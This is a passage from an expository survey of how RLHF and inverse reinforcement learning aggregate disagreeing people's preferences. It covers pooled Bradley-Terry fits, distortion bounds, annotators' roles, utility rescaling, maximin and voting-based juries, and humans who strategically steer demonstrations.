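| List of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
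| Same model, judged by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution reduced the preference for harmful responses only when the researchers judged each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which is low for a response that scores well on one standard and badly on the other. They did not train a chatbot on these reward models, so the test shows only which responses such training would favour.

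The distributions also help to detect hidden context. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. For the version that uses normal distributions, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on both together.

Judging by the 1st percentile makes sense for safety, where a strong objection from any side may be a good reason to refuse. But as a way of combining people's preferences, it almost gives a veto to any group larger than 1%. In the student example, the chatbot would still leave out the grant information even if the model learned the true distribution, because the 1st percentile would be −1, the loss to a high-income student.

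### Ranking an option below one that everybody likes less

If each option's score can be set separately and people answer without error, the pooled fit at least passes the unanimity test. When everyone prefers one option to another, the first beats any third option at least as often as the second does, so its Borda count is higher. But real reward models calculate scores from features of the responses, so they can't set each score separately.

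Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that a reward model that is linear in its features can fail both unanimity and majority agreement. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, restates the theorem, sketches its proof and simulates the example behind it. The example has three options and a near-copy of each:

| Option | First feature | Second feature |
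|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.02 |

In the simulation, 60% of voters give both features a weight of 1, and 40% give the first feature a weight of −1 and the second a weight of 0. Both groups prefer c′ to c by 0.01 points. The larger group prefers c′ because it gains more on the second feature than it loses on the first. The smaller group prefers it because it has less of the first feature, which they dislike.

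If everyone answered without error, the best fit to a, b and c alone would give the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of 0. Adding the near-copies hardly changes these weights, which combine the majority's liking for the first feature with the minority's indifference to the second, though nobody has both tastes. With these weights, the model ranks c above c′, even though every voter prefers c′.

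The fit also fails a version of majority agreement that applies to whole rankings. In the ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, a majority prefers the earlier option in every pair: all voters prefer c′ to c, and 60% prefer the earlier option in each other pair. A linear reward with weights of 1 and 1 produces this ranking, but the fitted reward does not. According to Rawat, the theorem covers a broad class of loss functions beyond Bradley-Terry, including every strictly convex loss that is lower for some correct predictions than for a tie.

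Rawat ran the simulation 30 times, with voters who occasionally made errors. The number of comparisons per pair ranged from 5 to 2,000. At 2,000, the Bradley-Terry fit failed both tests in every run. It failed more often with more data because the estimates got closer to the wrong ranking. A rule that Ge and colleagues designed to pass both tests never violated unanimity, and never violated majority agreement in runs with 100 or more comparisons per pair.

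But both methods ranked a first, and that option gave the worse-off group a utility of −2. A system that always picks the top-ranked of the six options would therefore choose a under either method. The difference would matter if the system had to choose between c and c′, for example because the other options were unavailable.

Researchers have also looked for ways to keep the Bradley-Terry model and still pass these tests. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites two results. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) restore both properties by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss. Xiao and colleagues (2025) find that RLHF satisfies majority agreement if a single evaluator labels each pair.

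The second result probably holds because an option's win rate against each rival is then either 0 or 1. Its Borda total is the number of rivals it beats, so an option that beats them all must come first. But these are majorities of recorded answers, not of people. In the example with A, B and C, suppose a different person, picked at random, labels each pair. A then has a 36% chance of beating both rivals, and B has a 40% chance. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

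### How much average utility pooling can lose

The failures so far concern rankings, but Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility people lose. They define distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility people get, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means people lose nothing, and 5 means they may get only a fifth of what was possible. In their model, everyone has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β.

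Even with unlimited data, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

if each person answers one question and there are many options. This limit is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10. It gets worse as people make fewer errors, because the error rate is the only evidence in the comparisons of how strongly people feel.

The proof uses a population in which every pair of options ties. With β = 5, for example, about 20% of people value one option, a, at 1 and every other option at 0. The rest value a at 0 and every other option at 0.1. When people compare a with another option, the minority almost always picks a and the majority picks the other option 62% of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons. The other options also tie with one another. The average utility of a is 0.20 and that of every other option is 0.08, but the answers don't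 show which option is a.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a majority of comparisons. They consider two settings, because developers usually penalise a language model for straying too far from its starting point. For large β, the worst-case distortions are as follows:

| Method | Free choice of policy | Policy must stay close to the starting model |
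|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no upper limit |
| Nash learning | About β / 2 | About β / 2 |
| Best possible guarantee with one comparison per person | About β / 2 | About β / 2 |

The exponential result arises when people mostly compare responses that the language model rarely produces. In an example with β = 10 and three responses, nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but one person in 4,000 values b at 1 and the other two at 0. If almost every comparison involves c, the rewards for a and b depend mainly on how often each beats c. Both rarely beat it, but b does so slightly more often because of the few people who prefer it. So b gets a higher reward than a, although its average utility is 400 times lower.

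If the language model can produce c, this does no harm, because c has the highest reward and is also what people want. But if the model almost never produces c before training and has to stay close to its starting point, RLHF moves it from a to b. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be if the comparisons follow the same distribution as the starting model's responses.

Gölz and colleagues also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site ranks the models with a pooled Bradley-Terry fit, so for large β, the top-ranked model could give users only about 1/β as much average utility as another model on the list. For some ways of choosing which models to pair, the gap has no limit. They find this worrying because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

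All these figures describe worst cases, so they don't measure how much real users lose. They also rest on the assumption that we can compare one person's utilities with another's, and making that comparison is itself a decision about how much each person should count.

### Whether a finer representation helps

The unanimity failure came from having too few features, and a reward model with more features can tell more responses apart. But the example with A, B and C shows that a majority can lose even if every option has its own score. Dong and colleagues study what happens between these extremes, when a model has more features but not a separate score for every option.

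They consider a reward model in two parts. One part, the representation, turns each response into a list of numbers, and the other turns these numbers into a score. Two responses with the same representation must get the same score. The researchers measure how far the model's loss (its average penalty for poor predictions) exceeds the lowest loss possible for anyone who knew the true win rates. They split this excess exactly into two terms:

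- embedding loss, which arises because the representation treats different responses as the same;
- agreement cost, which arises because no set of scores can reproduce the win rates that remain visible.

In one example, two-thirds of people prefer response 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. The model can represent the responses using one or both of two yes-or-no features. With only the first feature, responses 1 and 3 look the same, so the model has to predict a tie between them. With both features, the model can give all three different scores, but to match the preferences, each response would have to score 0.69 points more than the next one in the cycle. This is impossible because the three differences must add up to 0, and these would add up to 2.08.

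The excess loss in this example is about 0.057 per comparison whether the representation has one feature or two. It is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two. The better representation makes the disagreement visible but doesn't improve the predictions.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss that also has two parts. As the representation gets finer, the first part falls or stays the same, while an estimate of the second rises or stays the same. They tested this on simulated data and on three real datasets, including ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. As they added dimensions to the representation, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

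It is less clear that a finer representation alone can do harm. A model could ignore the extra detail and give every response the same score as before, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting, the lowest achievable loss should not rise. The lower bound restricts how far apart two scores may be, which sometimes rules this out. The increases in the experiments may come from a similar restriction or from imperfect fitting. A low loss would not show that people agree, because a coarse representation can hide their disagreements by averaging over them.

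### When pooling works

Pooling makes sense if people share an underlying reward and differ from it only at random. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) study this case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*. In their model, each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights are the shared weights plus random noise, and everyone acts optimally according to their own weights. The paper uses an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared moral rules to grammar. Speakers know the rules of their language but break them when tired or distracted, and people may follow a common morality in the same imperfect way.

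Assuming that people share an underlying reward changes which choices count as mistakes. If the ten people in the park share one, the two who take the muddy path are following a distorted version of it, and the majority's choice is good evidence of what is best for everyone. If they don't share one, the two want something different from the other eight.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that two of the methods described earlier, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum entropy, work reasonably well on pooled data from like-minded people. Both methods match the average features of everyone's behaviour. With enough data, the result is about as good, by the shared reward, as picking a person at random each time and doing what that person would do. To come within ε of this standard with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

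n ≥ 72 × ln(2 / δ) × d / (ε² × (1 − γ)²)

people, where d is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. With ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 266,000 people, each observed for 44 steps. The guarantee is probably cautious, and the paper notes that an earlier system for ethical dilemmas used data from 1.3 million people.

Following a randomly chosen person can do worse than following the shared reward, because that person's weights may be far from the shared ones. The paper bounds the expected loss under certain assumptions about the noise, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of features. Adding more people does not remove this loss. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no other method can do better.

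The proof uses a choice between three actions. Under the shared weights, one action is best, but the noise leads a third of people to prefer each one. A second set of shared weights makes a different action best but produces the same split. An observer who sees only the split can't tell which set is the true one, however many people there are.

This result requires people's deviations to be random and unrelated to one another. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that pooling ranks options by average utility under a similar condition. Pooling becomes risky when groups of people deviate in the same way, as the low-income students and the 40% who rank A last do.

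### Checking for blocs in the data

Inconsistent choices can come from errors or from different preferences. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) gives conditions under which a designer can tell the two apart using the data. Liang's idea is that people who share a preference deviate from the rest in the same way, whereas errors are scattered. A second preference is therefore worth adding if it explains many of the choices that the first one can't.

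In her main example, diners choose from menus drawn from ten main dishes. Some menus also offer frog legs, which diners take as a sign of a good chef, so they choose dishes that are hard to cook. Otherwise they choose easy ones. They also make occasional errors. The best single ranking of the dishes explains 47% of the choices, and two rankings explain 93%. A third adds only about 3 percentage points, and explaining every choice may take six. The sharp drop in improvement after the second ranking suggests two real preferences plus noise.

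To make this precise, Liang chooses the number of preferences k that minimises

k + λ × number of unexplained choices

so that a preference is worth including only if it explains at least 1/λ choices that would otherwise count as errors. She proves that, with enough data, this method finds the true number of preferences for a suitable λ. The preferences must lead to different choices often enough in the data, and errors must be rare. The more preferences there are, the rarer errors must be. With two preferences, her condition requires an error rate below about 27%, and with five, a rate of little more than 10%.

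The suitable range of λ depends on the error rate and on how much the preferences differ, and the designer knows neither. But if the method gives the same answer over a wide range of λ, and that answer is right, the designer can use the range to estimate limits for both.

The method fails if the questions don't reveal the difference between preferences. For example, it can't separate two groups of diners who have the same favourite dish if every menu includes that dish. It also can't find a preference that hardly anyone in the data acts on.

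Comparisons between two options are especially uninformative for this purpose. Any ranking and its reverse together explain every possible answer, so Liang's method can never find more than two preferences in such data. It also can't reliably tell one preference from two. In the population with A, B and C, the best single ranking leaves 27% of the answers unexplained. The same would be true if everyone agreed on that ranking but answered wrongly 27% of the time.

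Asking people to choose the best of all three options would help distinguish a divided population from one in which everyone has the same ranking but makes random errors. In the divided population, 60% would choose A, 40% would choose B and nobody would choose C. With random errors, some people would choose C as well, which two rankings alone can't explain because each has only one top option.

Another check is to ask the same people the same question twice. If 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, everyone gives the same answer both times. If everyone mildly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time, only 52% repeat their first answer. The designer has to record who gave each answer and leave enough time between the questions for people to forget what they said.

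## Deciding how much each person should count

Ana's answers moved the thermostat further than Ben's because she made fewer slips. That is reasonable if the residents were asked a factual question, such as whether it will freeze tonight, because a careful answer deserves more trust than a careless one. But if they were asked whether they want 20 or 22 degrees, Ben's slips are no reason to give his preference less weight.

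### What an annotator's answer is for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to settle the question, even if the designers disagree, because they represent the people whom the system affects.

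Designers who want annotators to reproduce the designers' own judgements can overrule any answer they think is wrong. OpenAI largely took this approach with InstructGPT, a language model it trained with RLHF in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off for hiring annotators, so an applicant with unusual tastes could fall below it without making any mistakes.

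If the answers are evidence about a fact, the designer should weigh them by reliability. Suppose Ana is right about frost 88% of the time and Ben 62% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and the chance of frost is 50%. When they disagree, Ana is right 82% of the time. The best way to combine many such answers is to weight each person by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often they are right. This gives Ana a weight of 2 and Ben 0.5, the same as their values of β, so a shared reward with a separate β for each person uses the right weights here.

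A person with authority counts because of who they are, not because they are likely to be right, so the designer can't discount Ben's vote for being unreliable. The designer may ask him more questions, or ask again when he is less tired, to help establish what his vote is. After that, his vote counts as much as Ana's.

Coyne applies the framework to several questions that a developer might put to annotators. The last column of the table adds what each role implies for somebody like Ben:

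| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | May a careless person count for less? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Yes |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's standards | Only if this gives a better estimate of the standards |
| Should the model say who won a disputed election, or decline to answer? | Authority | No |
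| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers, perhaps with some evidence about customers | Yes |

Annotators' role also determines how to check their answers. Agreement between them is a good sign if they are all trying to identify the same fact, but it is the wrong test for representatives, who may disagree because the public does. Coyne calls it self-defeating to recruit annotators for their representativeness and then remove those who disagree with the designers. Removing them can also mislead the public, since a company could present its own decisions as the public's and appear less responsible for them.

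Few annotators have the authority this role requires. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has none. A group can gain some if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to accept its decisions. Developers have mostly recruited annotators through online work platforms, which don't provide such a sample. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using the methods that select citizens' assemblies, letting the people affected elect representatives, or letting them delegate their say to someone they trust.

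### Counting what people would want if they made no mistakes

Even if Ben's vote counts in full, the designer has to decide which of his preferences to count. He set the dial to 18 because he expected a mild night, not because he wanted to wake up cold. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that we should count people's true preferences instead of the ones they show. By true preferences he meant those a person would have with all the relevant facts, after careful reasoning and in a suitable state of mind. On this view, setting Ben's heating to 20 on a freezing night doesn't override him, because it gives him what he was trying to get.

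*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises a similar idea in behavioural economics. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, want to steer people towards the choices they would make with full attention, complete information and complete self-control. The policy is meant to make people better off "as judged by themselves", because those choices reflect their own preferences. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker turn the idea into a calculation for a doctor who must choose for an unconscious patient using an earlier survey. They fit a model that includes the patient's loss aversion and distorted sense of probability, set those two parameters to their unbiased values, and choose the treatment that ranks highest under the corrected model.

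This works only if the patient has consistent preferences underneath the errors. Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no inner rational agent with such preferences. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while others who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this which figure is the mistake.

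To test whether better reasoning would settle such cases, they imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may still not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one in front, and Joe has no hidden preference for an economist to recover. If a rational person had to rank the two anyway, SuperReasoner might have to invent a ranking, which would be hard to call Joe's.

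The objection allows some corrections. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if it pays more than it needs to for the same energy, since prices rank the tariffs independently of anyone's taste. Ben's forecast is similar, because the temperature outside shows he was wrong.

Where there is no such outside standard, as with the mug, the choice of frame can change people's weights. Suppose the controller adds up money values, asking Ana, who already has 22 degrees, how much she would accept to give it up, and Ben how much he would pay to get 20. If the mug results carried over, Ana would count about 2.3 times as much as Ben even if they felt equally strongly. Asking both to choose between a temperature and a sum of money would treat them alike, even if neither frame measures a true value.

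A designer who wants to respect Ben's authority can also give him the forecast and let him set the dial again. This corrects his belief without anyone having to guess what a better-informed Ben would want.

### Mill's extra votes

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that people with better judgement should have more votes, because when people manage something together, the wiser person's opinion should count for more. He still wanted nearly every adult to have at least one vote, because rulers tend to overlook the interests of people who have none. Two years earlier, in *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform*, he had suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one and five or six for a lawyer or doctor.

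Mill insisted that anyone, however poor, should be able to earn the extra votes by passing an examination, and that the educated should never have enough of them to outvote everyone else for their own benefit. A pooled fit has neither safeguard. In the earlier example, one careful person outvoted two careless ones, and Ben can't sit an examination to get Ana's influence. The fit also gives more weight to people who choose more consistently, and consistency is a poor substitute for the wisdom Mill had in mind.

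One reply to Mill is that knowing more does not give a person the right to rule. David Estlund develops this objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). We may follow a doctor's advice about our health, but the doctor has no right to force it on us. In Coyne's terms, Mill moves from evidence to authority, which requires a further argument.

Estlund also objects that educated people may share biases related to their class, race or sex, which could do more harm than their knowledge does good. Shared errors make a group's vote on a question of fact less reliable. If five experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, their majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one expert. A majority of eleven ordinary people who are each right 65% of the time, with unrelated errors, would be right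 more often than that, at 85%. This follows Condorcet's jury theorem, which says roughly that larger groups are more reliable if their members are right more often than not and err independently.

Coyne adds that the people who would suffer a harm are sometimes the only ones who can foresee it, so education is not the only qualification, even for questions of fact. Mill's argument is strongest for questions like the medication dose, where knowledge matters and the annotators' own interests hardly do. It is weak when Ana and Ben choose a temperature for their flat. Britain gave some graduates and owners of business premises a second vote until Parliament abolished the practice in 1948.

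### Putting three people on one scale

To count everyone equally, the designer can estimate each person's reward separately, put the rewards on a common scale and then choose a rule for combining them. Fitting a single reward to everyone's pooled data also involves a choice of scale and combining rule, but the choice is implicit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of recent work, recommends using social choice theory to handle disagreement explicitly.

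Suppose the designer has inferred how three people, X, Y and Z, value three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| **Sum** | **10** | **2** | **6.4** |
| X, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Sum after rescaling** | **1** | **2** | **1.9** |
| **Lowest value after rescaling** | **0** | **0** | **0.5** |

Choosing by the sum gives A, or B after rescaling. If the designer instead wants the best result for whoever is worst off, a rule called maximin, the choice is C.

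Adding up the raw numbers treats one point as meaning the same for everybody, so X's preference between A and B counts as ten times as strong as Y's. Behaviour alone can't justify this, because the size of X's numbers depends on the β we assume for X. If we assumed a β ten times as high, X's numbers would all be a tenth as large, and B would have the highest sum.

Rescaling removes this problem by making the gap between each person's best and worst options equal to 1. It also removes any real differences in how much people care. If X would suffer badly under B and the other two hardly mind which option they get, B is a poor choice. When someone is almost indifferent, most of their estimated gap may be sampling noise, and rescaling makes that gap as large as everyone else's.

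The result also depends on which options are included. If we add an option D that X values at 5 and Y and Z value at −4, the gap between best and worst becomes five points for Y and Z, so their rescaled values are 0.8 for A, 1 for B and 0.94 for C. The sums are then 2.6 for A, 2 for B, 2.38 for C and 0.5 for D. A now wins, although D comes last and nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

There are other ways to rescale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each person's utility as a weighted sum of features. The overall size of the weights is arbitrary, so the method fixes it by making either the weights or their squares add up to 1. Both versions rank options the same way for one person, but they can rank them differently when several people's utilities are added together. Suppose one resident cares only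 about warmth, and another cares equally about warmth and savings. The second resident's weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in the first version, and 0.71 and 0.71 in the second. If a change reduces warmth by one unit and increases savings by 2.7 units, the sum of the two residents' utilities falls by 0.15 in the first version and rises by 0.20 in the second.

*DARC* (2026) combines the scores of several reward models after subtracting each model's average score for a prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. For X, Y and Z, this method would pick B, with a sum of 0.69 against 0.52 for C. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied ways of aggregating people's preferences over gambles all amount to adding up utilities, and differ only in the unit they use. Choosing a method of rescaling therefore means deciding what counts as an equal benefit for two people.

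### Adding benefits or protecting the worst-off

To use a sum, the designer has to compare gains, in this case whether moving from C to B helps Y and Z more than it hurts X. Maximin requires comparing levels instead, so the designer has to judge whether X under B is worse off than Y under C.

Two changes to the example show the difference. First, suppose X is ill and is one point worse off under every option than the rescaled numbers indicate. Every sum falls by one, so B still has the highest. But X is now at 0 under A, −1 under B and −0.5 under C, so maximin switches from C to A. Second, suppose everyone's well-being is really the square root of the rescaled number. Maximin still picks C, because taking square roots doesn't change who is worst off. But C now has the highest sum, 2.38 against 2 for B.

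In 1955, Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it, suppose that individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choices between gambles, and that society treats people alike and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Then society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities. But even a person's choices between gambles don't fix the zero point or the unit of their utility, so the designer can't use the theorem to decide between the raw numbers and the rescaled ones.

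Harsanyi also imagined people choosing before they know which place in society they will have. With an equal chance of being X, Y or Z, you would expect 0.67 from B and 0.63 from C on the rescaled numbers, so Harsanyi would choose B. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, but thought that people would protect themselves against the worst position. By that reasoning they would choose C, which has a slightly lower average but guarantees everyone at least 0.5, while B gives X 0.

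Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, defend judging a policy by its median effect, a measure that doesn't compare how strongly people feel. Economists often measure a policy's effect on each person by how much money that person could give up after the change and be no worse off than before. Suppose the policy replaces B with A, X would pay £10 for it, and Y and Z would each need £1 in compensation. The average is a gain of £2.67, which favours A, but the median is a loss of £1, which favours B. The average also favours people with more money, who can afford to pay more for what they want. The median breaks Harsanyi's conditions, so Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey support it with the condition that if everyone would choose one option more often than another, society must do so too.

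The median has the same weakness as a majority vote, since B would win even if X would pay £10,000 for A. The three people could also bargain over how much each counts, but the outcome would depend on what each would get if the talks failed.

### The rules people use when they help others

In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked people which rule a helper should follow. Participants imagined managing a hotel and having to serve the same drink to two guests. A table rated how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one table, the first drink made the guests' enjoyment most equal, the second was best for the worse-off guest, the third had the highest total, and the fourth gave one guest the highest enjoyment available. Each participant made 20 such choices, and each version of the task had 33 to 36 participants.

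Maximin, which puts the worse-off guest first, described participants' choices best. In the basic version, the worse-off guest's enjoyment was 19.7 standard errors higher than random choices would have produced. The figure was 11.2 for total enjoyment and 10.9 for equality. Maximin also described choices best when a robot served the drinks, and it made no difference whether the guests were friends or strangers.

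Participants behaved differently when they were one of the guests but did not know which. On the same measure, the total came slightly ahead of maximin, at 8.7 against 7.8. To find out which rule each person was using, the researchers also fitted a maximum-entropy model, the same kind used to infer the walker's dislike of mud. Fitting all the participants as one person gave a weight of 0.52 to maximin and 0.48 to the total. When the researchers fitted each participant separately and averaged the results, maximin still came first, but the rule of making one guest as happy as possible gained a noticeable share. Gates and colleagues suggest that a few participants followed this rule consistently but did not show up in the pooled fit. A designer who wants to adopt the rule people favour therefore has to decide how to combine their views about rules.

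The experiment is limited evidence for using maximin in an AI system. It had only two recipients and no harmful options, and the participants all had US internet addresses. The researchers also gave participants numbers to compare, so they did not have to work out a common scale themselves. Gates and colleagues expect that people would abandon maximin if another option had a high enough total. If one option gave each guest 4 and another gave one guest 4 and the other 80, they think everyone would choose the second, though maximin treats the two as a tie. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) found that context also matters. When people divided fruit between two recipients who needed its vitamins, 82% chose the maximin division. When the recipients merely liked the fruit, 28% chose it and 35% chose the division with the highest total.

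### Keeping people's rewards separate and then voting

A vote avoids the common scale by using only each person's ranking. Y and Z both put B first, so B wins a majority vote, however much X wants A. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow identified a drawback of using only rankings. Conitzer and colleagues summarise his theorem, which applies to rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and decides between any two options only by how people rank those two, it must make one person a dictator. Voting rules usually give up the second condition, so a third option can affect the choice between the other two.

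Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a system that learns separate rewards and then holds a vote:

1. From many people's comparisons, learn a small set of reward functions that everyone shares, along with each person's weights on them. With six shared functions, six numbers describe a person.
2. When a user asks a question, have the language model write several answers. A jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
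3. As values change, collect a few comparisons from new people, fit only their weights and add them to the pool of jurors.

Each juror has one ballot, which depends only on how they rank the answers and not on the β the designer assumes. Emil, whose influence grew when the designer thought him careless, would count as much as Dina. Carelessness still matters if a person has answered few questions. If Ben answered 20 questions about the same two temperatures, with β = 0.5 and a preference of one point, his reward model would have about a 14% chance of voting against his preference. After 100 questions, the chance would be below 1%. Giving everyone an equal say may therefore require asking careless people more questions.

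Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Their rewards depended on six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, and Freedman chose the typical weights for each century by hand. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted models ordered between 86% and 91% of pairs of answers correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

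When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they agreed on only one question out of three. On gender equality and marriage, the designer's choice of rule determined which century's answer usually won. The mixed jury usually chose the sixteenth-century jury's answer under plurality, which counts first choices, and under instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices. It usually chose the twentieth-century jury's answer under the Borda count, which a pooled fit applies without anyone choosing it, and under Copeland's method, which counts majority wins between pairs of answers.

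Freedman prefers instant runoff because near-copies of an answer can't change the result. Language models often produce several similar answers, which could otherwise split their supporters' votes.

The choice of jurors also determines who counts. Freedman suggests keeping only jurors recruited in the last ω rounds. If the population's values shift by at most δ per round, the resulting lag adds at most (ω − 1)δ / 2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's current values. A shorter window reduces this lag but leaves fewer jurors, who may represent the population less well.

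Adding a person takes little data. Freedman cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new user's weights. Learning the shared reward functions takes far more data, and the dataset must record who made each comparison. Freedman skipped this step in the test by assuming that the six moral concerns were already known. In a real system, if a person cared about something the shared functions didn't cover, their ballot would leave it out.

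If the records don't identify the annotators, a designer can still avoid fitting a single reward function to all of them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a collection of reward functions so that the share that scores one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer that answer. In the paper's tests, the collection matched these shares better than the best possible single reward function. Each reward function produces its own version of the language model, with no vote among them, so somebody still has to decide which version answers which user.

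## When people act to steer the inference

Suppose a machine watches two people each demonstrate a setting and then adopts the average. Farah wants 10 and Gus wants 0. If both demonstrate what they want, the machine settles on 5. If Farah demonstrates 20 instead, the average is 10, which is exactly what she wants. In a group of N people, her best demonstration is

N × what she wants − the sum of everyone else's demonstrations

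so with nine others at 0, she would have to show 100.

Gus can do the same. If Farah shows 20, he should show −20 to bring the average back to 0. She should then show 40, and so on until they reach the ends of the dial. The dial's range therefore decides who gets their way, even though its designer didn't know about the dispute. If the dial runs from −20 to 20, they finish at an average of 0, as Gus wants, but if it runs from −20 to 40, they finish at 10, as Farah wants.

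When only one person and one machine are involved, an unnatural demonstration can be a useful way to teach the machine, since nobody else loses, but here Farah gains at Gus's expense.

### Listeners who knew what the algorithm counted

People change their behaviour when they know what a system learns from. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 participants use a music player in two sessions. In the first, participants listened as they normally would. Before the second, the researchers gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those who were told that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who were told that it mainly used listening time.

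Half the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from the other half on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants said they adapt their behaviour on the platforms they normally use. Some ignore songs they like so that they don't get too many similar ones. It is hard to tell from clicks alone whether a listener is reacting to the song or to the algorithm.

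These listeners were steering only their own recommendations. The same habit affects other people when a system fits one objective to everybody.

### Multi-principal assistance games

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that acts for N people with different rewards. The setting is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed number of steps. Each person knows their own reward function, but the robot doesn't. People demonstrate trajectories, and the robot turns these into a policy. It aims to maximise a social welfare function, a rule that turns several people's rewards into one score, such as their sum or their minimum. Each person's payoff is

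α × reward from their own demonstration + (1 − α) × reward from the robot's behaviour

A small α means that the demonstration hardly matters to the person except through its effect on the robot.

A method is "straightforward" if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Averaging isn't straightforward, because Farah's best demonstration depends on what Gus shows. In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that very few methods of collective choice have this property, and in 1978 he extended the result to methods that involve chance. Fickinger and colleagues apply both theorems to demonstrations. If α is small enough and the method involves no chance, only two kinds of straightforward method remain:

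- a dictatorship, in which one person chooses among the possible trajectories;
- a two-outcome rule, which never allows more than two trajectories.

If the method involves chance, it has to be a lottery over two-outcome rules and rules under which a single person picks from a fixed menu of lotteries. (This version assumes that each strategy is the best one for a broad enough range of rewards.)

No one gains by voting falsely in a majority vote between two temperatures, because a false vote can only help the one they like less. With a third option, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the pooled fit puts B first, with a Borda total of 1.4 against 1.2 for A. A's supporters all rank B second. If slightly more than a third of them claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins.

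### Manipulating maximum-entropy IRL

Fickinger and colleagues tested how this works with demonstrations. Their simulated world was a 5 × 6 grid with three features, and each trajectory lasted 40 steps. The robot pooled one trajectory from each of two people, fitted a reward with maximum-entropy IRL, and followed the best policy for that reward.

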